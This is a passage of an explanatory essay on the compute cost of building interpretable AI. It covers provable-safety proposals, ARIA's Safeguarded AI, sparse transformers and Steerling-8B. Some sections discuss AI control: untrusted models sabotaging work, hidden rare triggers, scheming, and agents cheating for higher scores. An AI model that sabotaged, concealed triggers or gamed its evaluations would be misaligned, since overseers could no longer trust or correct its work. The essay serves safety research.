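How much these gaps matter depends on what people want from interpretability. Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would list every feature in a model, so that people could search the list for dangerous ones. A list that covers 97% of a model may not be enough, since a dangerous feature could be in the other 3%. Filan wants to find out before deployment whether a system might try to cause human extinction, which would require similarly complete coverage.

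Nanda's team aims for partial understanding that helps with a specific task. In 2025, it tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. A linear probe, which is just a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, did better, and the team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders. It now prefers projects whose usefulness it can measure. Some researchers defend this approach by arguing that if interpretability is ever to be useful, rough and incomplete interpretability should be useful already.

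A probe of this kind can make an opaque model safer to use without making it interpretable. It may detect most harmful requests and still reveal nothing about how the model would behave in untested situations. The parity argument's third premise is that people can trust only what they understand, and by that standard such a probe is not enough. Partial tools help opaque models compete with interpretable ones mainly if that premise is too strict.

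Estimates of how much researchers understand today vary with the standard they use. Cammarata, who counts neurons that someone can describe, says researchers can now understand most neurons in very large models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, wrote that they understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor*. His organisation uses a much harder test of understanding.

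### Explanations that compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center judges an explanation by how well it predicts a network's average behaviour, whether or not it makes sense to a person. The ordinary way to estimate such an average is sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. The typical error is

σ / √N

where σ measures how much the outputs vary. The centre wants a method that works from the network's weights and an explanation of their structure, without running the network on examples, and that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

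With one neuron this is easy. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4, takes two independent random inputs from a standard bell curve, and turns negative totals into zero. The total has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the average output is exactly

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

Sampling 10,000 inputs would give an answer with a typical error of 0.03, so the formula is more accurate and takes less computation. In a deep network, however, the neurons depend on one another, and estimates that ignore this become less accurate from layer to layer, so the explanation has to describe those dependencies.

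The method would be most valuable for rare failures. Suppose a model does something harmful only when two independent conditions hold, each of which occurs in one input in 30,000. They occur together in one input in 900 million, so a developer who tested a million inputs would almost certainly see no failure. Someone who knew how the failure worked could estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the two.

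The explanation could be a long file of numbers that only a program can use. People could then check the model without following its computation, so the model would still be opaque. But the approach fits Filan's first condition well, because the tool that reads the network would be a mathematical procedure rather than another opaque model. The extra compute could also be manageable. If finding the explanation took as much compute as training the model, k would be 2, which is a lag of about five months when compute grows fivefold a year.

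The centre's researchers have reached this standard only with tiny networks. As of January 2026, the largest trained network they believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters without fully understanding it. A language model with a billion parameters is more than two million times as large as the 432-parameter network.

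## The view that matching opaque models is not required

Several writers reject the conclusion that there is no way to build better understandable systems. The parity argument seems to lead to this conclusion if researchers cannot soon read a frontier model from end to end and interpretable designs also trail opaque ones, but these writers think at least one of the premises is false.

Some people reject the second premise, that the labour must come from AI systems people can trust. They argue that people can use an opaque model's labour without trusting the model if they can check what it produces. Others reject the fourth premise, that only a system near the frontier has enough skill. They think a weaker or more expensive transparent system could do the few jobs where trust matters most. The fifth premise, that developers pass over a method that lags, is false if laws or customers keep the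 method in use.

### A new paradigm before superintelligence

Carlsmith discusses several ways to make AI more transparent. Developers could build agents whose opaque parts communicate in words, interpret the networks they already have, or replace machine learning with a new paradigm that makes systems easier to understand from the start. He does not know what that paradigm would be, but one version would be a return to writing AI as ordinary code, which programmers would understand because they wrote it.

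Carlsmith himself raises the obvious objection that no rival to machine learning is anywhere near as powerful. He replies that developers could switch after AI reaches roughly human level, as long as they do so before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Opaque models of about human ability would do the research to find the new paradigm.

On this view, an interpretable system does not have to compete with the models of 2026, but it must be good enough when the time comes to switch, because a developer might otherwise find it cheaper to build an opaque superintelligence. The plan relies on AI help to narrow the gap before then. Even with that help, closing a large gap could take years, and nobody knows whether there will be that much time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

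Carlsmith calls this by far the most speculative approach to transparency. He says it is mostly a hope and offers very little guidance on building safer systems in the near term. A new paradigm could also bring its own risks, and a superintelligence might reason with concepts that no person can grasp, however clear its code is.

### Programs that come with a proof

Carlsmith's plan depends on people being able to tell good research from bad. Research on AI control makes possibly untrustworthy AI less dangerous to use by developing restrictions that limit the harm it can do, but people still have to judge the AI's work. They can do this most reliably when the work is a mathematical proof, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

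The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro built a proposal on this fact in *Provably safe systems* (2023). It has four steps:

1. AI discovers how to do something, usually by training a neural network.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do.
3. AI writes a program that does the same job as the network.
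4. AI writes a proof that the program meets the specification.

A small, simple program then checks the proof. AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and secure hardware would run only programs with a valid proof.

The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but the time to check one grows only linearly. If each step offered two choices, there would be about a trillion possible 40-step proofs, yet a checker could confirm the right one in 40 steps. The search gets much easier if an AI can split the problem in half, since each 20-step half has only about a million possible proofs. The checker for Metamath, a language for writing proofs, is 300 lines of code, so people can read all of it.

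Tegmark and Omohundro do not expect the finished programs to perform worse than the networks they replace. They argue that neural networks beat other methods at learning because an algorithm can adjust their weights smoothly, whereas searching through possible programs is much harder. Running a trained network is only arithmetic, and ordinary software can be just as efficient. If they are right, a system needs to be opaque only while it is learning an ability.

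The argument assumes that people or machines can restate what a network has learned in a form suited to proof. Copying a network's arithmetic into a program would preserve its performance, but the program would contain the same billions of weights and be no easier to verify. If the network's ability consists of a huge number of interacting shortcuts, as Wei Dai expected, even a better translation might be too complicated to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves think the insides of language models look far too messy to verify easily, which is why they want to replace the models.

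Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to make the translation. A model could write down what it knows as code, much as a physicist who can catch a ball can also write down the laws of its motion. But humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so they worry that a model might need human-level general intelligence to do it, and some researchers think that would be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could read the trained network and extract its algorithm, which would require automating the interpretability research that people now do largely by hand.

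Models have become much better at writing proofs about programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write programs that provably met them. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that partly automates verification. The success rate was 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in the language Lean. Newer models would probably do better.

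Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older Dafny test rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), 96% is the share of problems that at least one model solved, and the best single model solved about 89%. The older test is also easier, because the model gets a finished program and only has to add the hints that the verifier needs.

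A proof covers only what the specification states. It is fairly easy to specify that nobody may enter a computer system without valid credentials, but nobody knows how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". Tegmark and Omohundro propose to start with easier problems. There is also no accepted formal definition of a program that people can understand. A program could therefore come with a valid proof and still be opaque, and anyone who relies on such a program also has to reject the third premise, that people can trust only what they understand.

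### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is putting £59 million into related work, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's original plan, set out in Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was to use frontier AI to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits.

For a power grid, for example, AI would help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe. AI would also train a neural network to run the grid, and search for a proof that the chance of serious harm stayed below a set limit. A verified program would check the proof. People would have to audit the model and the specification, so both would need to be readable, but nobody would need to understand the neural network.

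The plan also took account of Sutton's bitter lesson by having people design only a language for describing the world, while AI would help fill in the descriptions. Dalrymple wanted to show that a verified controller could outperform uncertified ones and cope better with adverse events. This would make the controller competitive with existing systems on one narrow task, without having to match a frontier model at general work.

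In November 2025, ARIA stopped looking for a team to develop specialised AI for this workflow. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that recent frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected AI to gain many of the necessary skills without the programme's help. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for this work into tools that AI agents can use to build and check proofs.

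Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. Ammann's new plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, focuses first on cybersecurity. In a useful precedent from an American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such verification has taken far more effort for larger systems, but Ammann hopes that AI will change this before the British programme ends in late 2027. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems such as power grids.

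The changes came about because ordinary frontier models learned the skills faster than ARIA had expected, which supports the idea that opaque models can supply the labour. Dalrymple also points out that a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests, because a program has to be correct in every case the specification covers. But according to Ammann's plan, how much AI can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. As machines produce and check more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

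### What a weaker or more expensive system could do

Carlsmith expects agents that reason in words to become more expensive or less capable than agents free to reason in any way. He still thinks "occasional, very expensive, but still trusted advanced AI labor" could be extremely useful. A developer could reserve it for work where a mistake or deception would do the most harm.

Suppose that opaque models produce 30,000 pieces of work, and that it costs a trusted system 100 times as much to check a piece as it cost to produce it. Checking every piece would multiply the total cost by 101, but checking 300 at random would only double it. If 1% of the pieces contain sabotage, the sample includes at least one of them with a probability of

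1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A system far too expensive for ordinary use could therefore make widespread sabotage risky for the saboteur. It would be much less effective against rare sabotage. If only one of the 30,000 pieces is bad, a sample of 300 has a 1% chance of including it.

The checker must also be able to recognise sabotage. If it recognises only one in twenty of the bad pieces it examines, its chance of catching widespread sabotage falls from 95% to 14%. A trusted but weaker system might do better than that, because checking is often easier than producing. Carlsmith also suggests making up for a lack of skill by running many copies of the weaker system, giving it more time, or breaking the task into smaller parts.

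These methods work best when the trusted system is only slightly behind the system it checks. Carlsmith doubts that even a giant team of average workers from an online job site could evaluate research in string theory. By METR's measure of task length, a six-month lag shortens the tasks a system can handle by a factor of about 2.5, and a three-year lag by a factor of over 270. The fourth premise is therefore too strict if it requires parity, but a trusted system must still stay close enough in capability to the systems it checks, so it has to improve as the frontier advances.

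### Laws and customers that keep a lagging method in use

Rohin Shah, in a discussion with Daniel Filan, raised the idea of a law against building AI systems with more than a certain amount of compute unless their developers understood them mechanistically. Shah thought that research on mechanistic understanding could make such a law easier to comply with and more acceptable.

A limit like this would help interpretable models catch up, because opaque models could no longer grow. Suppose that the largest training runs are at the limit when the law takes effect, and that an interpretable method has a compute multiplier of 16, so it needs 16 times the limit to match the best legal opaque model. If its developers' compute budgets grow fivefold a year, they reach that level in about 1.7 years and pull ahead afterwards. Without the law, they would stay 1.7 years behind for as long as the multiplier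 stayed the same.

Better algorithms could undo this advantage if they helped only opaque models. At a tenfold gain each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the interpretable method would fall further behind despite the law, because its compute grows only fivefold.

Filan replied that if mechanistic understanding barely works or is extremely expensive, the law has little advantage over other laws against building powerful AI. Small improvements in understanding would then matter little unless they made it cheap enough for this law to become the best option. If understanding a large network cost hundreds of times as much as training it, as the rough figures from the same discussion imply, the law would in effect ban networks above the limit, because nobody would build them.

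Tegmark and Omohundro propose to enforce a similar rule through hardware. Sellers of powerful chips would have to ensure that the chips ran only programs with a proof of safety. They compare this to drug regulation, where companies invest heavily in clinical trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. However, such a rule would not necessarily favour readable programs, because a program can be provably safe in some respect and still be opaque.

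Dalrymple's original plan estimated how competitive a safe method would have to be for countries or companies to have reason to agree on it. In his simplified model, they could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees if those systems provided more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI while the restriction lasted, and made it safe to lift the restriction in less than 15 years. He thought people then expected about 3% and 30 years, and hoped a successful programme would change this to 6% and 13 years.

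A requirement of 5% is far below parity, but it applies only to parties that are willing to make an agreement and can trust one another to keep it. Ammann's revised plan says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and ARIA says that dangerous AI is more openly available than the programme had hoped. Both changes make it harder for an agreement to protect a slower method.

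Customers could also protect an interpretable system that does not match opaque ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that American government agencies prefer interpretable AI for high-stakes uses. An agency that did so would add the risk of not understanding a system to its price when comparing bids. For example, if it valued that risk at $4 million for a $10 million opaque system, it would treat the total cost as $14 million and choose a $13 million system that its staff could understand.

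The memo from the Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that agencies would first need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which is currently difficult. It also cites a 2021 warning from a national commission that leaders will not adopt AI that fails in harmful and unpredictable ways. Yet the memo also describes a growing desire to use opaque systems in high-stakes settings, which suggests many buyers will accept opacity if the system is useful enough.

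There are some signs of commercial interest. An ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people who manage supply chains for medicines and identified promising uses for AI with safety guarantees. But interviews are weaker evidence than sales, and buyers in regulated fields often want narrow systems. A bank that needs to explain why it refused a loan may buy a scoring system like the ones Rudin describes. That purchase would help fund small readable models but do little to advance interpretable systems that can do research.

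### When people cannot check the helper's work

An untrustworthy AI helper can do the most damage in work that people find hard to check. Carlsmith says that when people can no longer judge an AI's output, they have to judge the process that produced it, and that transparency can then help a lot. Opaque helpers may be good enough for proofs and measurable experiments, but research that is harder to check could still require a helper whose reasoning people can follow. This supports part of the argument that interpretable models need to match opaque ones.

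Ruling out scheming would not solve the whole problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan in which developers build AI agents for experimental safety research and confirm that they are not scheming. It warns that these agents can still make mistakes in work that people find hard to check. An agent with no hidden objective may also cheat occasionally to get a better score, and training can reinforce the cheating if nobody notices. Carlsmith is especially worried that people may not realise when they have lost the ability to judge an AI's work.

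A reader of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research argued that AI may be inherently better at speeding up capabilities research than safety research. Developers can judge capabilities research by fairly objective measures, such as revenue, and can recover from most failures. Safety research depends on human judgement, which may be faulty, and some failures would be permanent. If the reader is right, opaque AI systems that help with both kinds of research could still widen the gap between opaque and interpretable systems.

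The design of an interpretable system is easier to check than much other safety research. Benchmarks can measure its capability, and researchers can test whether people understand it by asking them to predict what it will do on new inputs or after a change to one of its parts. A dishonest helper would struggle to fake success across thousands of such tests. It might still hide a rule that applies only in a rare situation, as in Filan's example of a system that changes its behaviour when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Prediction tests would almost certainly miss that rule, so people would need to be able to read the whole program, including the parts that rarely run.

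A broader objection is that using AI to solve alignment only postpones the problem. One critic argues that AI companies adopt this plan because they do not expect to solve the problem themselves, and that they are staking everyone's survival on an untried method for a problem of unknown difficulty. The critic compares them to engineers who plan to land on the Moon in wooden rockets, do not know what material could survive burning fuel, and count switching from maple to oak as progress.

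Carlsmith accepts much of this. He says that no one, including him, has a detailed plan that warrants high confidence, and he thinks failure is highly plausible. But he thinks a workable plan depends on facts that researchers can learn only by experimenting, partly on AI systems that do not exist yet. He therefore wants people to try extremely hard to use AI labour on the problem.

The critic's objection also applies to the parity argument, which relies on AI to do work that people cannot. An interpretable helper would be easier to check, but nobody has used one to design a more capable successor either. The critic can understand a company that admits its plan is extremely risky and follows it only because its rivals would do worse, but still thinks the company is wrong. The critic would prefer a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. A halt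 would also remove the deadline in the fifth premise and give people more time to build interpretable systems themselves.

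## What built-in interpretability costs language models

OpenAI and Guide Labs have measured how far interpretable language models lag behind opaque ones, using designs that make very different amounts of a model readable. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers expose connections throughout the model and need 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B exposes only the last step of the computation, and the company reports that the penalty is very small.

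### How a weight-sparse model learns

In an ordinary transformer, a neuron has a weight for every number in the list that represents a token, so hundreds or thousands of inputs can affect it. Gao and colleagues allowed each neuron only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

Training the sparse models adds one step to the standard procedure. After every adjustment to the weights, a program keeps those furthest from zero in each matrix (a grid of weights) and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix held only 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 and the program could keep two, it would keep 0.9 and −1.2. The program keeps fewer weights as training proceeds, until halfway through, when about one in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can come back if a later adjustment makes it large enough.

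The models trained on up to 35 billion tokens of Python code written by versions of GPT-4, and most of them process only 256 tokens at a time, so they are far narrower than a chatbot.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

To see whether these models were easier to read, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. A second round of training gave every node (a neuron, or a channel that carries a single number) an on/off switch and set the switches to minimise

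task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

A node that is off stays at its average value, so it no longer responds to the input. The researchers usually searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. Such a circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15).

The circuit that closes a Python string with the right quotation mark works as follows:

1. At the opening quotation mark, an early block of neurons produces two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it shows where the string began. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
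2. At the end of the string, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal from there.
3. If the copied signal is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

The model can still do the task with everything outside such a circuit switched off. When the researchers instead switched off only the circuit, performance collapsed.

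The explanation covers only what these parts do in this task. The circuit's two central neurons and two central attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main channels in the circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues thought someone could probably work out the first circuit without knowing the task in advance, but would find it difficult to do so for the second.

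### What the extra compute buys

When the researchers compared sparse and ordinary models that predicted code about equally well, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

When the researchers allowed fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size, the circuits became smaller and easier to read, but the predictions got worse. When they made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both readability and predictions improved, because training had more freedom in where to place the connections. This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that larger models will sacrifice less capability for interpretability. However, a larger model also has more zeros, and today's hardware spends time multiplying them.

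More training helped less, because it improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Ordinary language models owe much of their progress to longer training on more text, so a sparse design would lose one of the main ways to catch up if that training made it harder to read.

Gao and colleagues estimate that interpretable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable opaque ones, for both training and use. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, interpretable models would lag by 2.9 to 4.3 years. The researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so nobody knows whether a frontier-scale model would be interpretable even after that delay. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

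Part of the multiplier comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its circuits for multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, so its developers must either multiply the zeros too or use the general-purpose circuits, which are about 16 times slower. The team found the slower circuits worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

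Better software would help, but the way training works limits the gain. Training involves three large multiplications of about equal size for each matrix of weights. Zeros in the weights can shorten two of them, but not the third, which computes how to adjust the weights, because it multiplies two matrices that are not sparse. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times faster. A threefold speedup would reduce a multiplier of 100 to 33, and the lag from 2.9 years to 2.2. The researchers think they could also approximate the third multiplication, but they do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

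They therefore do not propose to train an interpretable frontier model in this way. One of their suggestions is a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, which researchers could study for patterns that also occur in larger models. Even this would be expensive. Training compute is roughly 6 × weights × tokens, and GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

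If a sparse model as good as GPT-3 needed 100 to 1,000 times GPT-3's training compute, it would take 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a readable equivalent of a 2020 model would take 1.5 to 15 times the compute of GPT-4.

Another suggestion is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple translators between the two at each layer. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A sparse model limited to an important area such as deception might take much less compute to train than one that covered everything. It would help researchers interpret an opaque model but would not compete with it.

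### How many of the surviving weights people can describe

Small circuits for 20 chosen tasks do not show how readable the rest of a sparse model is. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights across ordinary text. They set sampled weights to zero one at a time and noted where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

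To score a rule, they restored the removed weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.0009, the other places account for 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 100% − 10% = 90%, which is 80%. To pass, a rule had to score at least 75%, work on new text, and apply to no more than half of all tokens.

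| Model | Share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 15.0% |
| A sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| An ordinary model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where sparsity increased the share of weights passing the test more than sixfold. Yet 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed. Some of these have almost no effect, which leaves little to describe, but only about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. A weight that fails may still belong to a circuit that people can follow. But a multiplier of at least 100 has so far produced a model in which most nonzero weights have no short description of their own.

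### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction into concepts

Guide Labs took a much less demanding approach. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model has about 33,000 concepts that the company named in advance and about 100,000 that it discovered in training. An otherwise ordinary stack of transformer layers reads the text and produces a list of numbers, h, for each token. The model then splits the list into three parts:

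h = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The named part is a sum over the named concepts, where each concept's fixed list of numbers is multiplied by how active the concept is. The discovered part is the same kind of sum, but over concepts that nobody chose. The residual is whatever these two parts leave out.

The model computes a score for each possible next token linearly from this list, so the score is also a sum. In an invented example, a score of 2.9 for "shares" might consist of 1.8 from a concept for investing, 0.2 from one for risk, 0.6 from discovered concepts and 0.3 from the residual. If a user switched off the investing concept, the score would fall to exactly 1.1. When the company asked the model whether to put all one's savings into a single stock, the main concepts behind part of its answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

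Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with blank positions and fills them in, instead of always writing the next word. It works on blocks of 64 tokens. Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model learns in training what a blank means, so a user can replace a word in the prompt with a blank and measure how much that word affected the output.

### Training the concepts

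Training Steerling-8B requires examples of each concept, so the company first had language models tag samples of text and merge the tags into a library. A smaller model then labelled the whole training set, about 11 billion passages. Assuming two operations per weight per token, running this 600-million-weight model on 1.5 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B.

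Training then minimised a sum of four terms, as Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes:

prediction loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss + λ₃ × independence loss

The concept loss measures whether the model recognises the named concepts in a passage. The labels apply to whole passages, so the model combines its estimates for single tokens. If it gives a concept probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the probability that the concept occurs at least once is

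1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to represent what the correct named concepts leave out. The independence loss penalises overlap between the named and discovered parts, since otherwise the model could store the same information in both.

### What remains unnamed

On average, concepts account for 87.6% of the finished model's scores and the residual for the rest. But that figure includes both named concepts and discovered ones, whose meanings nobody chose. The layers that determine which concepts are active are as opaque as those in any other transformer. In this respect Steerling-8B is much less transparent than a sparse model, whose circuits extend back to the input. Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the entire model.

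The residual also explains why the design can do little harm to the model's predictions. The model defines the residual as h minus the two concept parts, so the three always add up to h. When the trained model runs, it therefore passes on h, just as it would without the concepts. The concepts divide the prediction into parts without restricting it. Only training pushes the model to use them, through the extra losses and the random deletion of some of the residual.

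Guide Labs tried training without a residual, which would force everything through the concepts, but kept the residual because too much capability was lost without it. In February, the company had reported that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results could be correct, since a model trained with a residual may differ from one that never had it. The company's claim that its design loses little capability refers to the version with the residual.

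### How it compares with other models

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The table gives the company's figures, with averages recalculated without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Average of all seven | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
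| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 60.4 + 2.4 = 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B outperforms models with comparable training budgets, but it beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on average only because of its score on GSM8K, a math benchmark. It trails both on the average of the other six benchmarks. Its GSM8K score mostly reflects its training data. The score was 14.0 after the main training run, and in a trial, training on 10 billion more tokens with a large share of mathematics raised it to 44.1. LLaDA, another diffusion model, used about twice the compute and averages ten points higher across all seven benchmarks.

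None of these comparisons isolates the effect of interpretability, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. LLaMA2 dates from 2023, so Steerling-8B had the advantage of later datasets. The company also reports on its own product and chose the models to compare it with. It has released the base model's weights, so others can repeat the benchmarks.

### From a fixed cost to an improving one

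A better test is to train the same model with and without the concepts. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) did this for Guide Labs in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, using ordinary and diffusion models at three sizes. The two models in each pair had almost the same average accuracy throughout training. The paper calls interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small penalty that does not grow with the model. The models' ability to detect concepts stayed about the same as size increased.

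By June 2026, Guide Labs was making the stronger claim that interpretability improves with scale. It reported that four measures improved with more training compute: how well the model detects concepts, how separate the named and discovered parts are, how much of each prediction comes from concepts, and how well the words a concept promotes most match its name.

The two claims do not directly contradict each other, because the December result compared model sizes and scored detection by AUC, while the June result measured concept loss against training compute. But the concept loss is part of what training minimises, so its fall with more training is unsurprising. The long Steerling-8B run was also less tidy than the small experiments. Its concept loss fell early and then rose slightly, and the overlap between named and discovered concepts increased sharply in the final third. Further training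 with a revised method reversed part of that increase.

The evidence for a fixed penalty covers a narrower range of compute than the company's "three orders of magnitude". The models without concepts used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, a 17-fold range, and those with concepts used up to about 3 × 10^20. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10^22, but the company reports no matching model without concepts, so the penalty at 8 billion weights is an extrapolation.

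The fitted curves are not quite parallel either. For ordinary language models, the loss fell with compute as C^−0.060 without concepts and C^−0.070 with them. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. If these trends continued, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the opaque ones. Guide Labs gives a more modest explanation. Every model used the same concept library, which was a heavy burden for the smallest ones. It made up about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million parameters, but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. This part of the penalty shrinks with scale only if the library stays the same size, and Guide Labs hopes to expand it to millions of concepts.

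The company also used its small models to forecast Steerling-8B's loss. It predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72, about 4% higher. By the rule of thumb that loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, a 4% difference corresponds to about a factor of two in compute, so the forecast is too imprecise to rule out a compute multiplier of that size.

### Why a constant gap in loss may not be a constant cost

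Even if the gap in loss between interpretable and opaque language models stayed constant, interpretable models could need a growing multiple of the opaque models' compute to close it. Loss appears to approach a floor, since no model can predict every word, and the closer a model gets to that floor, the more compute it needs to lower its loss by the same amount.

Suppose that an opaque model starts 1.0 above the floor and halves that distance with every hundredfold increase in compute, and that the interpretable version is always worse by 0.05. At a distance r above the floor, the multiplier is

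k = ((r + 0.05) / r)^6.64

where 6.64 is the exponent that corresponds to halving the distance for every hundredfold increase.

| Compute (start = 1) | Opaque model's distance from the floor | k | Lag when g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 years |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.125 | 9.3 | 1.4 |

If the gap were instead a constant share of the distance from the floor, k would stay the same. These cases are hard to tell apart in the small experiments because the curves differ little over a 17-fold range. In the table, the lag is still fairly short after a millionfold increase, so a growing multiplier need not make a design uncompetitive if its initial penalty is this small.

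### Other designs

Developers have tried for several years to train language models that are easier to interpret. In 2022, Anthropic tested the Softmax Linear Unit (SoLU), a different rule for calculating a neuron's output that left the rest of the transformer's computation mostly unchanged. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, SoLU increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text.

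The newer *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) changes how information moves between tokens by replacing attention with 32 channels per layer, each with a learned list of numbers called a prototype. Earlier tokens write mostly to the channels whose prototypes they resemble, and the current token reads from the channels in a similar way. Each channel keeps only a running average, so unrelated meanings in the same channel would blur together. This encourages each channel to specialise, and one came to represent "woman".

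In the largest test, the Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a transformer of the same depth and width. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. The losses were therefore about 3.38 and 3.25, again a difference of 4%, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.2 and a lag of half a year. The conversion is rough because the models were small and learned from only 250 million tokens. A language model used as a judge preferred the Prototype Transformer's writing samples to the other model's.

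The perplexity gap hardly changed, from 15.0% to 14.3%, when the researchers enlarged the model and its data together. But it grew with longer texts, from 15% at 256 tokens to 34% at 2,048 in the small version, probably because too much information had to pass through the channels. A wider model reduced the problem. Frontier models read far longer texts, so the lag at their scale could be much longer than half a year.

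| Design | What people can read | Largest test | Compared with | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Connections throughout the model | Tens of millions of nonzero weights, up to 35 billion tokens of code | Ordinary transformer of equal capability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Prototype Transformer | Channels that carry information between tokens | About 40 million weights (estimated from its layer sizes), 250 million tokens | Transformer of equal depth and width | 14.3% higher perplexity, or k of roughly 2 |
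| Steerling's concept module | The last step, as a sum of concepts | Pairs of models at up to about 10^20 FLOP | The same model without the module | Small, according to its developer |

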